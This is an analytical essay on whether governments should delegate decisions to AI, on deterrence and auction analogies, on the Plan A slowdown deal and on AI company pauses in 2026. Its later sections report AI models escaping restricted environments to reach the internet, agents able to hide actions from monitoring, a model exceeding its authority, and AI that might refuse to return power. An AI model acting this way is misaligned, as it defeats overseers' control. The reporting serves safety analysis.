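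The essay's boldest reply is that keeping people in charge would disenfranchise far more beings than handing over would. If AI systems can have feelings, almost every future being with feelings may be digital, and denying digital beings political rights would exclude nearly everyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that there could be a quadrillion digital minds for every human one. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't take that number literally, but concludes that handing over might greatly benefit billions of beings for each person who lost a vote.

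This reply is weaker than its numbers make it seem, because the digital minds don't exist yet. People could first decide how many to create and what rights to give them, and a handover would take that decision away from them. The comparison with elections is also incomplete, because voters can dismiss their representatives. Bentham's Bulldog partly accepts this, and suggests that an early handover should include a legal process for people to take back control. He also asks why human power that may later pass to AI is less risky than AI power that may later pass to people. One answer is that people can hand power to a stronger system whenever they choose, but that system can refuse to give it back.

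There is also no guarantee that anyone will build such systems. In the discussion of the scenario *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of its authors concedes that making AI this good at philosophy may be very difficult and may not happen by default. Greenblatt and Stastny see a commercial reason why it may not, since customers can't easily tell good judgement from bad on questions that take years to resolve.

### What would change either side's mind

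The claim that checking takes about as long as doing the work is the easiest to test. Researchers could plant errors in AI-written studies of strategy or safety, then compare how long experts take to find them with how long they would take to do the studies themselves. If checking took a hundredth of the time, a careful company could keep its checks and still be fast enough for the lower estimates of the workload. If it took nearly as long, people who want both speed and human review would have to choose one.

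Both sides also need to know whether tests catch schemers. Developers can deliberately train some models to scheme, mix them with ordinary ones, and see whether testers can pick them out without being told which is which. If testers caught nearly all of them, including the most capable, an early handover would look much safer. The evidence would still be indirect, because a model trained to scheme may show signs that a natural schemer wouldn't. If testers often missed even weak schemers, there would be little reason to believe that handing over to weaker systems makes the tests trustworthy.

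It also matters whether people could take their power back. AI systems might return decisions to people, so *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* advises against dismantling human institutions during a handover. Trial handovers of minor tasks could show whether systems return authority on request and whether people can still use it. A failure would be a serious warning, though success with a weak system would be little evidence about a stronger one.

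No experiment can measure the chance of rescue, so the companies and governments involved would have to estimate how likely an agreement, an intervention or a stumble is in the coming months. In the invented example, someone who puts that chance at 2 per cent a month should hand over now, and someone who puts it at 6 per cent should wait, even if they agree about everything else.

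## What makes letting windows pass affordable, and can it last?

People can't control whether an agreement or a rival's mistake will save them, but they can make missing an opening less harmful. Armed forces have done this with nuclear weapons, economists have proposed a way to do it on stock exchanges, and a group of forecasters proposed one for AI in July 2026.

### Riding out an attack

In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist and deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling called the advantage of firing missiles before an enemy can destroy them the "premium on haste". He considered it the worst mischief anyone could build into military forces, because it gives frightened leaders a reason to start a war that neither side wants.

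He had explained the logic in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other is thinking the same thing.

Suppose a nuclear war does 60 units of harm to a state if it strikes first and 100 if its enemy does, while peace does none. The state does better by striking first whenever it thinks an enemy attack is more than 60 per cent likely. If it moves most of its missiles to places the enemy can't reach, an enemy attack might do only 65 units of harm, because the enemy could no longer disarm it. It would then have to be more than 92 per cent sure of an attack before striking first made sense. It could usually wait for better information, which is why Dvorkin thought Soviet leaders would have waited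 during the false alarm of 1983.

The United States relies mainly on submarines to keep some of its missiles safe from a first strike. Each of its Ohio-class submarines carries up to 20 missiles, and the navy keeps several of them hidden at sea. In a 2020 report on nuclear strategy, the Defense Department stated that the country could launch its missiles during an attack but did not rely on doing so, because its forces could withstand a first strike. In 2013, President Obama had directed planners to reduce the role of launching under attack but to keep the option.

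A state can build such forces without any goodwill from its rival, as long as the rival can't find the submarines or shoot down the missiles that survive. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report that some analysts expect AI to threaten both conditions, by locating submarines and mobile launchers or by making an impenetrable missile defence. They also cite James Fearon, a political scientist who thinks that countermeasures would defeat even a superintelligence at these tasks. But they point out that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch.

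The main criticism of the American version is that the country also keeps about 400 missiles in silos at known locations. A president who received a warning would have only minutes to fire them, so William Perry, a former defence secretary, argued in 2016 for scrapping them. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer, argued that in practice the military would lean towards launching on warning despite the policy, because the president and the communications network might not survive the first strike. Riding out an attack also leaves cities unprotected, even if it preserves the ability to retaliate.

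The governments could prepare something similar against A. Their worst fear about the forty minutes is that A will absorb B and nobody will then be able to resist it. They would be better placed with power stations that run without outside networks, offline backups, and computing power and trained staff beyond A's reach. In the simple model, these reserves lower *q*, the chance that a missed window loses everything. If *q* falls from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent, the governments keep 80 per cent of their influence after passing up 100 windows, instead of 74 per cent. With one window a month, the break-even yearly risk of delegating falls from about 3.6 to 2.6 per cent.

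Such reserves would probably protect the governments less well than submarines protect a nuclear power. A submarine only has to stay hidden until someone needs it. A powerful AI system could weaken a government without attacking anything, for instance by winning over voters or making companies dependent on the system.

### Auctions that ignore microseconds

Hidden submarines help a state survive if it responds slowly, but others can still gain by acting faster. On a stock exchange, the people who write the rules could remove the gain from speed.

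Most exchanges handle orders one at a time as they arrive, so a few microseconds decide the trading races. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) compared two nearly identical investments: S&P 500 futures traded in Chicago and a fund traded in New York that follows the same index. When one price moves before the other, a fast trader can profit from the gap. Between 2005 and 2011, the time a typical gap lasted fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit from each gap barely changed. Firms' heavy spending on speed affected which of them captured the profits, but not the total available.

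Budish and his co-authors proposed dividing the trading day into intervals of perhaps a tenth of a second. Traders would submit sealed orders during each interval, and at the end the exchange would match all of them at a single price.

Suppose an auction is held every tenth of a second, or 100,000 microseconds, and one trader is 50 microseconds faster than another. Her advantage matters only if news arrives in the last 50 microseconds before an auction, or about one time in 2,000. Otherwise, both traders can act on the news in time and must compete on price. If a share jumps in value from £10.00 to £10.10 while someone's offer to sell at £10.00 is still standing, the fastest buyer currently makes 10 pence. In an auction, rival buyers would push the price up to almost £10.10, and the seller would keep most of the gain.

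An exchange could make this change without fast traders' agreement, because anyone who wants to trade there has to follow its rules. But in later work with Robin Lee and John Shim, Budish argued that exchanges have little reason to make it, since they earn money by selling fast connections and data. Taiwan's stock exchange went the other way in March 2020, replacing auctions held every few seconds with continuous trading. Critics also say that auctions delay people who need to trade immediately to limit a loss, though few people would notice a delay of a tenth of a second.

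Governments could use the same idea for some deals between AI systems. If all sellers of computing power had to leave offers open for two days and then accept one price, the governments could bid without giving C any authority. The price might be out of date by then, but nobody would need a fast agent to get it. The rule would not help with B's collapse.

### A slowdown that both sides can check

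The AI Futures Project wants governments to agree on rules before systems as strong as A and B exist. *AI 2040*, the announcement of the group's Plan A, describes how the United States and China could delay superintelligence until 2040, which the group calls a recommendation, not a prediction. The group thinks superintelligence would otherwise arrive in about 2030.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how two countries that expect each other to cheat could still make a deal. It depends on controlling the specialised chips that AI needs:

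- **New chips.** Only a few companies design advanced chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors from both countries could make sure that they go only to licensed customers.
- **Existing chips.** Most are in data centres the size of small cities, which are hard to hide. Customer records would lead to most of the rest. The plan's authors think the two countries could find 98.5 per cent.
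- **Use.** Both countries would move their chips into licensed data centres, where each could install monitoring equipment and send auditors to check the other.

According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who published an interview with Kokotajlo, the first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and later equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report independent of the plan, also concludes that countries could check each other's data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

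Companies would also have to publish their research. In Axios' *First look* at the plan, Kokotajlo said they should be open about "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Publishing would reduce the reward for speed, much as an auction does, because a company has less reason to hurry if it knows its competitors will copy a discovery within weeks. A country that misses a discovery could also catch up by reading about it.

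The two countries would together raise a shared limit on AI capabilities. In the mid-2030s they would pause at systems about as able as the best human experts and spend years using them for safety research. Around 2040, once they were very sure of the systems, they would give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while people continued to run everyday government. So the plan postpones a large handoff of decisions to AI but does not rule one out.

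Even with this slowdown, change would feel fast. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work by 2036 or 2037.

The plan depends on the rival's consent, unlike a fleet of submarines. Astral Codex Ten argues that China would agree because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would suit it. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and notes that China leads in batteries, drones, robots and much else. It doubts that such a confident country would accept one of the most intrusive deals in history. A co-author of the plan replied that whichever country is behind will have more reason to want a deal, which seems right, but it also means that the country in front will have less reason to want one.

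The plan's authors put the chance that governments adopt it, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. If they did, it might not last. *five counterintuitive insights from plan a*, written by one of them, reports a colleague's estimate that such a deal has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading in its first ten years, or nearly 7 per cent a year if the risk is the same each year. The writer himself puts the risk of a secret project overtaking the deal, or being on track to, at about 20 per cent. He still thinks a well-run slowdown would give a 95 per cent chance of a great future, compared with 50 per cent for a crude one that only limits computing power and 20 per cent with no slowdown. These are one person's guesses, and the 95 per cent assumes that the plan goes as the scenario describes.

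### If the deal breaks down

During the slowdown, companies would keep building data centres. The plan calls for this because spare computing power lets companies use safer methods that are less efficient. But if the slowdown broke down, the extra computing power would also make the race that followed much faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* compares the extra chips to flammable material stored inside a city that has stopped a fire at its gates.

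The AI Futures Project estimates that AI systems improve themselves about five times faster with ten times as much computing power. Computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. If a runaway race would have taken a year without the deal, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and about 15 hours in 2040.

The plan would make the new data centres easy to destroy. The United States would build its new ones in Mongolia, within reach of China, and China would build its own in Canada, within reach of the United States. Each country's chips would stop working without regular coded messages from the other. If either country broke the deal, both would lose the new computing power and go back to smaller reserves, divided roughly as they were before the deal.

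This would in effect return both countries to their starting positions, and it might work as long as a cheater needs weeks to win the race. Suppose inspectors take two days to notice a violation and leaders take two more to decide what to do. They would still have more than a week to act in 2033, but in 2040 the race would be over before the inspectors noticed. By then, a deal meant to spare people from acting at machine speed would itself create a brief opening, probably a decisive one.

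Forethought doubts that leaders would act even if they had time. A country that cheated could rebuild quickly unless the other side also destroyed the cheat's chip factories and robot workforce, which would by then be most of the economy. Retaliating would not win the victim the race either. Under the plan, China would hold 20 per cent of the world's computing power in 2040 and the United States 35 per cent, but their shares of the reserves would be 8 and 80 per cent, so China would lose ground by destroying everything. Nuclear deterrence works because each side holds back for fear of the other's response, while this plan depends on a country attacking when it knows it will suffer the same loss.

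Forethought suggests, as one possible fix, letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without a human decision if they detect a violation. This would bring delegation back at the most dangerous point of a plan designed to avoid haste. The systems would have a much narrower mandate than C, because they would only enforce a rule that both governments had publicly agreed on. But a false alarm would destroy much of the world's economy, and nobody could reverse it.

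It also has no clear signal to detect. The online critic points out that radar can show that missiles are in the air, but people would have to rely on a panel of quarrelling experts to learn that a dangerous AI race had begun. The critic also complains that the plan gives governments no procedure for settling disputes short of destruction. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain, threaten and yell until Xi agrees to ban a new training method. The plan's author replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt something better, and thought that openness combined with a mutual threat was already a big improvement on today.

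Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that vulnerable infrastructure does not necessarily produce stability, and that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient places instead of countries with interests of their own. The comparison with submarines supports his first point, because leaders with hidden submarines can wait, knowing their missiles will still be there tomorrow. Exposed data centres give a country planning to cheat a reason to disable the other side's weapons first.

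Forethought would reverse this order, first freezing the number of chips and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if that went badly, but they would find it very hard to destroy existing ones. The same option value favours waiting before delegating to C. However, software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and small, efficient models may be harder to understand than large ones.

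The breakdown risk also matters more if people think disaster is unlikely without a deal. If disaster is 99 per cent likely anyway, a faster race can hardly make things worse. If it is 10 per cent likely, because a shortage of chips would have kept the race slow, building the chips could be a serious mistake.

### When being slow helps

Being slow can sometimes be an advantage. Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* that a threat works only if the victim can receive it and comply, so someone who can't do both is a poor target. A robber has no reason to threaten a shop assistant who can't open the safe before morning, but only if he knows about the time lock, so the shop needs to post a notice about it.

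Suppose A tells the governments to hand over half their computing power within ten minutes or lose their electricity. If C has the power to bind them, A has a good reason to make the threat, because C can accept in seconds. If every government has to consent and that takes two days, nobody can accept in time, and the threat would only start a fight. Giving C the authority to accept good offers also makes it possible to force bad ones on it.

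This protection fails if the rival doesn't know about the delay or doesn't believe in it, or if it sets a deadline that even slow governments can meet, such as three days. It also fails if the rival wants something it can take without anyone's agreement. Schelling later distinguished between taking a thing by force and making someone hand it over, and slowness protects only against the second. A rival might need a signature to get a treaty, but not to steal chips. And if the rival does attack, a slow government can't end the attack quickly by surrendering.

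Biologists have found a different advantage in being slow. They often compare evolution to the Red Queen's race in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, where she has to run just to stay where she is. A parasite that evolves faster than its host tends to gain at the host's expense. But in *The Red King effect* (2003), Carl Bergstrom and Michael Lachmann showed that when two species benefit from each other, the one that evolves more slowly can end up with the larger share of the benefits.

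An invented example shows why. Members of two species meet in pairs, one from each species, to divide 6 units of food, and each individual is either modest or greedy. Two modest ones get 3 each. When a greedy one meets a modest one, the greedy one gets 4 and the modest one gets 2. Two greedy ones fight and get nothing. Suppose one species adapts almost at once while the other hardly changes. If more than a third of the slow species is greedy, members of the fast species do better by being modest, because fights are so common. Once they are all modest, greedy members of the slow species do better than modest ones, so the slow species gradually becomes entirely greedy and gets 4 of every 6 units.

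If every starting mixture is equally likely, the slow species gets the larger share two-thirds of the time, compared with half the time if both species adapted at the same speed. In effect, the fast species adjusts to whatever the slow one is already doing.

The result reverses if greedy individuals lose little by fighting each other. If two greedy individuals still get 1.5 units each, the fast species becomes modest only when more than two thirds of the slow species is greedy, so the slow species comes out ahead only one time in three. Gokhale and Traulsen (2012), in *Mutualism and evolutionary multiplayer games*, also found that faster evolution can be favourable when more than two individuals interact at a time, even if slower evolution would win between pairs.

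Governments that never sign anything in less than two days could benefit in the same way. If A needs an agreement with them, would be hurt by a failed negotiation, and knows they won't change the rule, it has to make offers that are still good after two days. The first two conditions wouldn't hold if A could get computing power elsewhere. An AI system can also think ahead, which evolving species can't, so A might announce a fixed position of its own before the governments did.

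### Restraint among AI companies in 2026

Submarines and exchange rules protect against rivals who don't want to slow down. An AI company that slows down on its own has neither protection, and several companies tried this in 2026.

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the company's promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under such a rule, the size of the lead limits how long a company can pause. If it is five months ahead and considers three months significant, it can stop for two. If every company adopted the rule, only the one in front would ever pause.

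*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, also describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on tools for slowing down together.

OpenAI paused twice anyway, both times after its systems had escaped their restrictions. In August it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety, according to Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026). That pause lasted two weeks, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), though the company's largest planned training run waited until 28 August. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI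 resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authority in internal tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed. ABC News warned in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that putting the agreement into practice would be harder.

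Amodei went further on 30 November. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed pre-training, the longest and most expensive stage of developing its next flagship model, from November to January. Amodei wrote that no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted stronger safeguards first. This voluntary pause came nine months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause.

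The main known drawback of these pauses so far is lost time. The table compares their lengths with the American lead over China, which the critic of Plan A estimated at perhaps eight months.

| Pause in 2026 | Length | Share of an eight-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, some advanced training, August | 2 weeks | 6% |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September | 11 days | 5% |
| Anthropic, pre-training of its next flagship model | at least 6 weeks | 17% |

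The shares probably overstate the loss. Anthropic's smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay, but by no means all. Kokotajlo also argues that Chinese companies build largely on American progress, so China slows down when the Americans do. A pause may give away much more to a domestic competitor, because six weeks could be a company's whole lead over another American firm.

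There is also little sign yet that investors punished Anthropic for the pause. Its shares rose 16 per cent on the day of the announcement, but UA.News reports that a stockbroker recommended them and an index provider added them that day, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the pause. If the delay continues past January, its effects might show up in the second half of 2027. More than 100 employees were moving from other work to safety and security, on top of dozens of engineers who had already moved.

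The September pause was also useful because OpenAI used it to let teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet, including one in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. But The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had found other weaknesses in a review earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes three weeks after training resumed.

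All of these pauses gave up openings that lasted weeks or months. To take advantage of OpenAI's 11-day pause, a competitor had to train a better model or win over customers before it ended, and OpenAI's managers could change their minds at any point. The pauses are therefore evidence that companies will sometimes accept a delay they can measure and reverse, but we can learn little from them about whether anyone would pass up a forty-minute chance to cripple a competitor.

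### Turning pledges into rules

Neither company thinks voluntary restraint is enough. Amodei now wants American law to require risk assessments, outside audits and evaluators working inside companies. He also wants it to limit how fast AI can improve itself and how fast the strongest models advance. Under one proposal, a company that had trained a much stronger model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one, with some exceptions for safety work.

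Unlike an auction, such a wait would not cancel a lead, because a company that finishes a week early also ends its wait a week early. But it would limit how often a lead could compound, since a company could complete at most four to six rounds of improvement a year. Regulators would also have two or three months to examine each new model, which is enough time for people to deliberate.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied the same day, proposing to cap how far AI may exceed human intelligence and to raise the cap only as safety methods improve. They suggested tracking a model's "perplexity", which measures how well it predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, so their figures are hard to compare. Without a shared measure, the cap would be easy to evade. Altman and Brockman did not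 explain who would enforce it.

Competitors may not be free to agree on a slowdown by themselves, because a court could treat the agreement as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether such an agreement would be legal. A law would solve that problem, but President Trump was sceptical of the September calls to slow down, and Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, does not think the industry needs to. Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies train on, so it would get fewer orders if they trained fewer models.

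Critics suspect that the companies are protecting themselves from competition. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to get rules written in its favour. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, thinks slower progress would suit the laboratories because each new model costs far more than the last. If he is right, the pauses are less of a sacrifice than they appear, but they are also more likely to last because they save the companies money.

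That reasoning applies only to companies near the front. A company that is behind gains the most from ignoring a pause, and so far nobody has paused long enough for one to catch up. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would extend its delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January. If a competitor has released a stronger model by then, Anthropic will have to choose between its safeguards and its competitive position. Since February, its policy no longer requires it to choose the safeguards.
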